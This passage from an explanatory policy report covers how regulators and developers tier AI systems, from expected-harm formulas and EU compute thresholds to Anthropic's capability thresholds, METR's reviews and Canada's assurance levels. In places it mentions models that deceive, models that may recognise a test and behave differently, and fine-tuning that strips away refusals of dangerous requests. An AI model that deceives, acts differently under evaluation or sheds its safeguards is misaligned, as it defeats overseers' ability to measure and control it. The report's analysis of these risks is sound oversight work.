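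Because intrinsic risk does not depend on the technology, the same questions can apply to conventional software. In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues examined 163 automated decision-making systems in New South Wales agencies. Three fifths of those that were high-risk under the state's earlier framework did not meet the AI Act's definition of AI, so a government that scores only systems that meet that definition could miss most of its high-risk ones.

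### Estimating expected harm

An organisation with enough data can skip the bands and directly estimate expected harm, the average harm a system would cause over many repetitions. Gasiola and colleagues write it as Σ P(E) × s(E), the probability of each harmful event E multiplied by its severity, summed over all events.

Suppose a benefits system wrongly rejects 200 claims a year, costing each affected claimant €3,000, and has a 0.1% chance each year of a data leak that would cost claimants €50 million in total. The rejections contribute €600,000 (200 × €3,000) and the leak contributes €50,000 (0.001 × €50 million), so the expected harm is €650,000 a year. An authority could set a boundary between tiers at €500,000. This method uses the numbers directly instead of sorting them into bands, so it avoids the ranking errors that bands cause. It also counts small harms that add up.

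The method handles rare disasters poorly. The leak would be by far the worst event, but it accounts for less than 8% of the total expected harm. If it were the system's only risk, the expected harm would be €50,000 and the system would fall into the lower tier. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot and argue that it conflicts with the AI Act, which bans some practices because of how severely they affect people's rights, regardless of probability.

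The estimate also depends on how the assessor treats harms that have not happened yet. A frequentist, who estimates probability from observed frequency, may assign them a probability of zero, while a Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and so gets a figure above zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the frequentist approach rewards providers for collecting little data, because they will then observe no harm.

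A regulator can reverse this incentive by requiring providers to use the upper end of the plausible range of error rates. If a provider tests 1,000 decisions and finds no harmful errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 6,000 harmful errors a year for a system that makes two million decisions annually. If the provider tests only 100 decisions, the upper limit rises to about 3%, or 60,000 errors. More testing therefore helps the provider of a safe system. But this cautious figure can put a harmless system in a high tier when its provider cannot afford a large test. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability.

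### Recent proposals for the AI Act

Gasiola and colleagues propose assessing severity first. A regulator would set a severity threshold and estimate probability only for systems above it. This saves effort because probability takes a lot of work to measure. They find the same order in the AI Act, where Annex III lists uses with severe potential effects and an exemption then allows some of them to leave the high-risk tier.

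The result depends on whether a regulator assesses probability or severity first. Starting with probability would exclude rare disasters, and starting with severity would exclude frequent mild harms. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the total effect could be serious. If an assessor rates the severity of a single post, the platform falls below the threshold and the assessor never considers the number of posts. A severity-first scheme should therefore rate the total effect on one person over a period such as a year.

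They combine this approach with a balancing analysis of the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, the reduction in risk that regulation would bring, and the cost of regulation to providers, deployers and regulators. The regulator picks the lowest tier at which the balanced risk is acceptable.

Counting benefits is the most contestable part of this proposal. It explains why the Act permits some intrusive uses for medical or safety reasons. But if a tier depends on benefits, readers can no longer tell from it how dangerous a system is, and providers would have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do. The proposal also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, and Gasiola and colleagues regard the choice of method as political.

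### Whether harms to rights fit on a numerical scale

All these calculations need a number for severity. Assessors can often find one for money or injuries, but scholars disagree about whether a number makes sense for rights. One objection is that a right is either violated or not, but the dispute also involves other issues.

Impact is hard to score, partly for practical reasons. Someone whose data a company has exposed may lose no money and suffer no injury, but may fear future misuse and stop saying certain things online. Two people can experience the same intrusion very differently. One system's effects may also spread to millions of people in ways nobody can trace.

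Choosing a unit is a deeper problem. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission concluded that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts sometimes put a price on them. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Gasiola and colleagues cite this case as evidence that quantification is possible, but it is weak evidence for tiering because damages compensate one person for a past violation. A regulator cannot use them to determine how many such violations would be as bad as one wrongful arrest.

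Gasiola and colleagues argue more convincingly that assessors can rank harms without pricing them. EU courts already have to judge how serious an interference with a right is before deciding whether it is proportionate. Each time a court decides that one right outweighs another in a particular case, it adds to a ranking that assessors could use. This kind of scale is ordinal, which means that it ranks "major" as worse than "moderate" but doesn't specify by how much.

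The UK toolkit treats scores on an ordinal scale as if they were quantities. It lists equity, fairness and public trust as impacts that teams cannot quantify, but tells teams to consult experts and stakeholders, score these impacts from 1 to 5, and multiply each score by likelihood.

Multiplying likelihood by impact requires scores that reflect how far apart the levels are, as well as their order. Suppose risk A has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2, and risk B has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4. A scores 10 and B scores 8, so A comes first. Some scholars space the impact levels geometrically, so that each is, for example, twice the one below (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). On that scale A still scores 10, but B scores 16 (2 × 8) and comes first, even though the likelihoods and the order of the impact levels haven't changed.

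Canada's questionnaire has the same problem, because adding points also assumes that the distances between answers mean something. Gate questions and the highest-rating rule only need the answers to be ranked, which makes them easier to defend for harms to rights. The highest-rating rule does require "major" to mean something similar for privacy and health, which a consequence table like Australia's is meant to ensure. An organisation that prefers to add or multiply should publish the spacing it has chosen and recalculate its scores with at least one other spacing. If a system's tier changes as a result, a person should decide which tier it belongs in.

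## Classifying general-purpose models when the use is unknown

Lists and scoring schemes can classify a system only if its use is known, and a general-purpose model has no known use when its provider releases it. The same language model may draft menus for a café, rank job applicants and answer a stranger's questions about toxins. If regulators classified each model by its worst possible use, nearly every capable model would be in the top tier.

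When regulators and developers don't know how a general-purpose model will be used, they classify the model itself by things they can observe before anyone uses it. These include the amount of computation used to train it, the size of its developer, and the dangerous capabilities that testers find in it.

### Systemic risk under the AI Act

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these extra duties cover open-source models too.

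Systemic risk means risk specific to the most advanced models, with effects large enough to matter across the EU market. A model falls in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The provider can contest this presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

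A lower threshold helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations, combined with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier working paper had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the Commission raised the threshold tenfold before applying it to anyone.

Providers in the upper tier can follow a Code of Practice to show compliance, but unlike a harmonised standard, it gives them no presumption of conformity. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models.

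### Estimating training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the length of its training text can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the model.

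Meta published both figures for its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. The largest has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold. A smaller version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the presumption does not apply to it.

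The formula covers only the main training run. A recital of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also counts compute used for other work meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Another 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations would bring the smaller Llama model to the threshold. For compressed or distilled models derived from larger ones, the Commission's guidelines also count the original model's compute. Otherwise a provider could train a very large model, release only a small copy and stay in the lower tier.

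Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and it leaves less room for argument than a capability test.

### Why a compute threshold dates

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported that it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. A month later LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine compute thresholds.

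If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 will take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2027, so models with that capability can fall far below a threshold of 10²⁵.

The threshold also becomes too broad over time, because the Act defines the upper tier by comparison with the most advanced models, and those keep improving. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations may have been among the best in 2024 and be ordinary now, yet the presumption still covers it. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Raising it releases outdated models but misses more of the efficient ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Designating models individually avoids this problem, but someone has to examine each one.

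A third difficulty is that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers only computation done before a model is released, and not computation done when it is used. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the 70-billion-parameter Llama model uses about 7 × 10¹³ operations to write a 500-token answer. If a company adapts the model to reason through 50,000 tokens before it answers, each answer takes about a hundred times as much computation, and the model may solve problems that it previously failed. Two deployers could therefore run the same model with very different abilities and see the same tier in its documents.

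### Developer size in US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds the EU threshold but not California's. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

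New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

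A revenue threshold is easy to check against a company's accounts and spares small firms a burden they may be unable to carry, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could spend $2 billion of investors' money on a powerful model while earning nothing, and a company that gives its model away may earn little from it even though anyone can download a copy. If the threshold were $500 million, a developer whose revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million would move up a tier without changing its model.

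These laws leave much of the classification to the developer. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses the thresholds. Developers' frameworks for setting such thresholds began as voluntary documents, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the AI Act.

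### One developer's capability thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. It took effect in February 2026, and Anthropic last updated the policy on 26 May.

| Risk | Roughly when a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | It could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use one |
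| Novel chemical and biological weapons | It could significantly help an expert team cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets, and it has some ability to act on its own and deceive |
| Automated research and development | It could replace or dramatically speed up top research teams in fields that affect international security |

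The table summarizes the February wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but outsiders comparing two reports then have to check whether the model or the threshold changed.

The first threshold triggers the most concrete safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers that detect and block requests and answers useful for making such weapons, and it protects the model's parameters from theft. To guard against misalignment, it monitors what models do inside the company, confines them to restricted computing environments and reviews the code changes they propose. It must also argue in periodic risk reports that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the policy provides for external review of those reports.

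A safeguard can fail without anyone noticing. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and made its assessment of known weapons less favourable as a result.

The consequence of crossing a threshold has also changed. Under the first policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that version 3 drops the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Calvin also objects that the "frontier compliance framework" Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy is weaker and has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both changes as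 necessary for flexibility. Their disagreement matters for tiering because a tier that requires a published argument is much less demanding than one that can halt a release.

The EU's Code of Practice also expects providers of systemic-risk models to have a safety framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities that the Code requires them to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. This should mean that someone other than the manager who wants to release a model also judges whether it has crossed a threshold.

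### How hard capability judgements are to verify

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, has reviewed several of Anthropic's judgements. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They relied mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on the safeguards or alignment training working, so their argument weakens as models become more capable.

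They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. That doubt makes a "low" rating much weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the methods return "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is higher. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance of low risk from 50% to only 56% (0.9 ÷ 1.6) after seeing a "low" rating.

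Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a regulator or customer with only the public report would probably have been too optimistic. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

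More access did not make the evidence easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the same access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It found it plausible, but could not settle, that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

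An earlier review, published by METR (2026) in May, examined Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research. Anthropic had rated the risk as very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the rating because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

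Testing a model directly also has limits, because the tasks may be too easy to show the most it can do. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but asked for more time, tests and information to be confident. By November, the same problem affected public models. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A poor result can also be misleading, because testers may have failed to draw out an ability or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

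Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that talk of verifying and auditing is premature while companies make few standardised, falsifiable claims about risk and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Of the three triggers, capability is the most closely tied to the danger but also the hardest to check, whereas an auditor can check a revenue figure in an afternoon.

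The usual timing of tests is also questionable. Companies tend to assess a single model when they release it, though staff may have used it internally for months by then. METR's June progress report (2026) describes periodic assessment of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment risk.

### From the model's tier to the use's tier

A model's tier does not determine the tier of a system built on it. The smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters) took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, far below the systemic-risk line, but an employer's tool that uses it to rank job applicants is still high-risk. A café's menu-writing app is minimal-risk even if it is built on the most powerful model available, though the model's provider has the heavier duties. A model's provider may itself supply a high-risk system, for instance by marketing its own assistant without limits on its use.

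The AI Act connects the two classifications through documents. A model's provider must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Those companies give deployers instructions if their own systems are high-risk. A hospital buying a triage assistant can then rely on the model provider's tests for weapons knowledge, which it could not repeat itself, and focus on testing whether the assistant recognises a stroke.

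The hospital still has to classify its own use, because the provider's evidence describes the model under the provider's conditions. A provider can report how often the model answered medical exam questions correctly, but it cannot know how often the assistant will misread this hospital's referral letters, whether it will do worse for patients who speak little English, which records and tools the hospital will connect to it, or whether tired nurses will stop questioning its advice. Tests for catastrophic misuse don't cover any of this, so a model can pass them all and still give advice that leads staff to send a patient home wrongly.

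Fine-tuning can make even the model-level evidence obsolete. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May explains. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/5,000 of the threshold. Far less fine-tuning than that can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A deployer should therefore ask which version the provider tested and what anyone has changed since.

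Some harms arise only when many deployers use the same model. If 300 employers rank applicants with tools built on one model, and the model scores people who took years off to care for relatives too low, the same people may be turned down everywhere they apply. Each employer sees an ordinary set of rejections and classifies only its own tool. The model's provider knows it has 300 customers in recruitment but never sees whom they reject.

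## Setting the assurance required at each tier

Putting a system in a tier changes nothing until someone attaches requirements to that tier. The scheme's designers have to decide which requirements apply to every system, which increase with the tier, and how to divide reviewers' limited time.

### What to scale and what to keep constant

A scheme can scale six features of assurance separately. The table gives an example from each end of the range.

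| Feature | In a low tier | In a high tier |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of testing | The team tries the system on a sample of past cases | Testers also look for rare failures and try to make the system fail |
| Independence of the reviewer | A colleague from another team | An outside expert with no stake in the launch |
| Seniority of approval | The programme's manager | The head of the organisation |
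| Human involvement | Staff can correct the system's decisions | A person makes every final decision |
| Disclosure | A general notice that the organisation uses AI | Reasons for each refusal, and a published review |
| Monitoring | A check once a year | A check every week |

These features catch different problems, so one is a poor substitute for another. A senior approver is unlikely to find a flaw that the testers missed, but they can refuse to launch a system that a project manager is under pressure to deliver. An officer who makes the final decisions may correct individual mistakes, but finding a pattern across thousands of cases takes monitoring.

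Other duties should be the same at every tier because classifying systems correctly depends on them. Without records of complaints about low-tier systems, for example, nobody would discover that one belonged in a higher tier.

Canada imposes many duties that apply at every tier. It amended its directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft behind that amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), requires every department to test its data and model for accuracy and unintended bias before launch. Departments must also monitor outcomes on a schedule, record complaints and cases where staff overrode the system, assess security risks, consult lawyers at the concept stage, and tell clients how to challenge a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on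 Automated Decision Making* adds a report in which a senior official confirms in writing that the department has complied.

### Canada's four levels

The table summarizes the draft's requirements for each impact level. The adopted text numbers some clauses differently, so departments should check the wording in force.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
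| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert | At least two qualified experts |
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same as Level I | Notice also points to a published explanation of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation on a website | Also individual reasons for any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
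| Human role | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Training | How to use and explain the system in general terms | Same as Level I | Recurring training that includes technical aspects | Same as Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

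From Level II upwards, departments must also analyse how the system could affect different groups of people.

The draft amendment to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* mainly raised the requirements for the lowest tier. Under the earlier version, a Level I system needed no notice, training or special approval. Departments could also avoid peer review by publishing the system's specifications in an academic journal, an option the draft removed.

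The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends using experts from outside the department and suggests allowing one to three months for the review. It warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems, since each would have a reason to be lenient. Reviewers start by checking the questionnaire answers that determined the system's impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause until the department has dealt with them. At Level IV, reviewers must produce at least two independent reports. Reviewers may rely on the department's documents without rerunning its tests, so they can miss faults that don't appear in those documents.

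The largest increase in requirements is between Levels II and III, where a person has to start making the final decisions. Credit for several minor safeguards can lower a system from Level III to Level II, which removes both that requirement and the need for the deputy head's approval.

Two of the six features, testing and scheduled monitoring, do not vary with the level. The draft requires both for every system, but it does not require deeper tests or more frequent checks at Level IV than at Level I. It also sets no pass mark, so a department can know who must approve its system but not how accurate the system has to be. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive recalled that departments kept asking what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one.

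### The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

The AI Act has one set of requirements for all high-risk systems. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 of the original Act into 87 requirements. Four raters judged whether each one mainly addressed a risk specific to AI (such as biased training data) or a process or document.

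| Subject | What the provider must do | Requirements | Mainly about AI-specific risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, reduce and keep reviewing risks | 18 | 0 |
| Data | Use relevant, representative data and look for bias | 19 | 11 |
| Technical documentation | Describe the system so that authorities can assess it | 6 | 0 |
| Record-keeping | Make the system log events automatically | 8 | 0 |
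| Information for deployers | Supply instructions that state the system's limits | 16 | 2 |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | 12 | 8 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | 8 | 6 |

Of the 87 requirements, only 27 (31%) mainly address AI-specific risks, while 40 concern processes and 20 concern documents. These counts don't measure how much work each requirement takes, and making a model accurate may take longer than all the record-keeping. All four raters were AI engineers or researchers from the same institution, and lawyers might have sorted the requirements differently. The raters agreed least about which requirements addressed AI-specific risks.

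Providers must also run a quality management system, monitor their products after release and report serious incidents. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

Because the tier is so broad, the Act leaves providers to decide much of how assurance should vary within it. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an "acceptable" residual risk, which can mean different things for exam-marking software and a surgical robot. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets these terms as the engineering rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, a provider keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. If the risk is still unacceptable, the provider should not release the system. Teichmann acknowledges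 that the Act gives no numerical limit for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, so two providers could apply the rule honestly and stop at very different points.

### Who checks a high-risk system

For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance and declares that the system meets the requirements. *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB*, a guide from the software company SoftwareSeni, gives job screening, education and credit assessment as examples. The same applies to systems that help decide welfare claims or asylum applications.

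Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers may assess their own biometric systems only if they follow harmonised standards or official specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the system. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment required by the product's own safety law, which usually involves an outside body.

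A "high-risk" classification is a poor guide to how independent the reviewer must be. A company could supply software for assessing asylum claims in the EU without having an outside expert examine it, while a Canadian department would need a published expert review for any system at Level II, the second-lowest level. The EU requires far more documentation, which an authority can inspect later, but an inspection after release can't protect people whose claims the software has already misjudged.

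### How far the EU's standards have got

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into something a provider can measure. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, which was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

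By October 2026 only one standard, EN 18286, was available. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and according to Digital Policy Alert, a Commission decision in the Official Journal gave it legal effect on 14 October. Providers that follow it are now presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements.

EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, including who is responsible, how it controls changes and what it documents. Quality management falls under Article 17, outside the 87 requirements that Schnitzer and colleagues counted. A company that makes CV-ranking software could follow EN 18286 fully and still not know how accurate its rankings must be. Every new biometric system on the Annex III list will need an outside assessment if the standards on subjects such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity are not ready by December 2027 and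 the Commission has not issued specifications instead.

These standards will largely determine how much testing a high-risk system gets, but outsiders find it hard to follow how the committees write them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls on the Commission to make sure the standards bodies work more openly.

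### The minimum practices for US agencies

The US memorandum M-25-21 also has a single upper tier, high-impact AI, for which it sets seven minimum practices. Before using a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, benefits, data and costs and includes an independent review. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor its performance and effects, train the people who operate it, make sure a person can intervene, offer a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public.

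An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or data may test the system by feeding it inputs and examining the outputs. This can show how often the system is wrong on the cases tested, but not why, so it is hard to predict how the system will treat unfamiliar cases.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put the practices in place. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the practices, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver. Unlike Canada's directive, the memorandum also lets agencies exempt small, short pilots.

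### Dividing 1,000 hours among 200 systems

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 hours of expert review a year for 200 systems, of which 10 are high-risk, 40 medium-risk and 150 low-risk. An equal split gives each system five hours. The low-risk systems then take up 750 hours in total, and the high-risk ones only 50.

Five hours is too little for a serious review. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a review method on a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. The interviews alone took 4 to 8 hours for the first tool and 7 to 14 for the second, not counting the time needed to analyse the answers or test a model.

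A tiered split could give each high-risk system 50 hours, each medium-risk system 10 hours and each low-risk system about 40 minutes. Forty minutes is enough to read the classification record and confirm that the team has met the baseline duties.

To compare the two splits, assume that every ten hours of review halves the preventable harm that remains in a system. If a system starts with *V* units of preventable harm, *h* hours of review then prevent:

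harm prevented = *V* × (1 − 2^(−*h*/10))

The table assumes that *V* is 100 for a high-risk system, 10 for a medium-risk one and 1 for a low-risk one.

| Tier | Systems | Hours each, equal split | Harm prevented in the tier | Hours each, tiered split | Harm prevented in the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 5 | 293 | 50 | 969 |
| Medium | 40 | 5 | 117 | 10 | 200 |
| Low | 150 | 5 | 44 | 0.67 | 7 |
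| Total | 200 | | 454 | | 1,176 |

The tiered split prevents 76% of the 1,550 units of preventable harm, while the equal split prevents 29%. This advantage depends on the assumed difference in preventable harm between the tiers. If all 200 systems started with the same preventable harm, the equal split would be better, because the first hours spent on any system prevent the most harm.

### Where another hour removes the most risk

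Even the tiered split could be slightly better. One more hour prevents about 0.21 units of harm on a high-risk system that has already had 50 hours, but about 0.33 on a medium-risk system that has had 10. The organisation should therefore move hours from the high tier to the medium tier until an extra hour prevents the same amount of harm in both.

The next hour of assurance work may also reduce harm more on a system with less remaining risk. Suppose one system has an expected harm of €1 million a year, but engineers have tested it for years and ten more hours would reduce the harm by only 1%, or €10,000. Another has an expected harm of €100,000 a year, and ten hours would reduce it by 30%, or €30,000, because nobody has examined it before. The ten hours should go to the second system, although the first is ten times as risky.

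Further review may achieve almost nothing for a dangerous system whose main problem is its purpose, because more testing will only confirm that it does what its designers intended. The organisation would do better to restrict the system or stop using it.

The timing of review matters as well. Kim and colleagues found that the document-tagging tool began because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. Its designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". A few hours of review at the start might have prevented the whole project, while later review could only document its failure. The researchers studied just two systems and examined this one after the company had withdrawn it, so the case illustrates the value of early review but doesn't prove that it works better.

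Canada's peer review comes much later because reviewers need to see the system the department will launch. An organisation with 50 hours for a high-risk system could use ten at the design stage and keep 40 for the finished version.

### What an under-classified system loses

If someone mistakenly puts one of the ten high-risk systems in the low tier, it gets 40 minutes of review instead of 50 hours. Under the same assumptions, the review prevents about 5 units of harm instead of 97. Eight such mistakes would cancel the advantage of the tiered split, unless the organisation noticed the spare hours and used them elsewhere.

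Placing a system in too low a tier also removes protections for the people it affects. Suppose a Canadian benefits system belongs in Level III but its questionnaire puts it in Level I. The system can then refuse a claim without a person making the final decision, and the claimant gets no individual explanation. An assistant deputy minister can approve the system without the deputy head. The system also skips peer review, in which an expert would have checked the questionnaire answers and might have found the error.

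In the EU, a provider that wrongly treats a system as exempt may skip all 87 requirements. It might still test the system voluntarily, but the deployer would have no right to the instructions and logs that could reveal a fault.

### Safety cases

Two systems in the same tier can need very different evidence. One way to handle this is with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The author breaks a main claim into smaller claims and links each to evidence.

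The argument also has to cover harm a system could cause while doing its job well. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* therefore separates what a system should achieve from what it must not do to others. For example, a self-driving car should get into the correct lane before a turn, but it could pass every test of that requirement by cutting off other drivers. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other drivers to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply.

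Consider software that suggests how urgently nurses should see patients in an emergency department. Its main claim might be that, for adults at this hospital, using it doesn't delay stroke treatment compared with current practice. Three smaller claims could support this:

- The software recognises strokes from notes that this hospital's nurses write.
- Nurses notice and correct it when its suggestion is wrong.
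- Nurses can sort patients safely when the software is unavailable.

For the first claim, the provider might report a test on 1,000 past patients in which the software missed no strokes. On a checklist, this would count as a completed test. A reviewer of the safety case would ask how many of the patients had strokes. If 12 did, the software could still be missing up to 22% of strokes, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 strokes and no misses, the limit would be about 1%. The second claim needs different evidence, such as an exercise in which the hospital secretly inserts wrong suggestions and counts how many the nurses catch.

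Exam-marking software could be in the same legal tier, but its safety case would contain none of these claims. It might instead need evidence that the software marks unusual but correct answers fairly, and that pupils can get a mark changed before they lose a university place because of it.

AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) asked the Canadian government to make safety cases mandatory for advanced AI in federal institutions, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. The draft amended directive does not require safety cases. Writing and reviewing a good one takes a lot of skilled work, so it would make little sense to require one at Level I.

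Safety cases can also be one-sided, because the author, usually the provider, sets out to show that the system is safe and may leave out evidence that it is not. Checklists largely avoid this problem because every provider must answer the same questions. A sensible top tier would therefore combine a short list of compulsory tests with a safety case, and give an independent reviewer time to look for flaws in the argument.

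### What compliance costs

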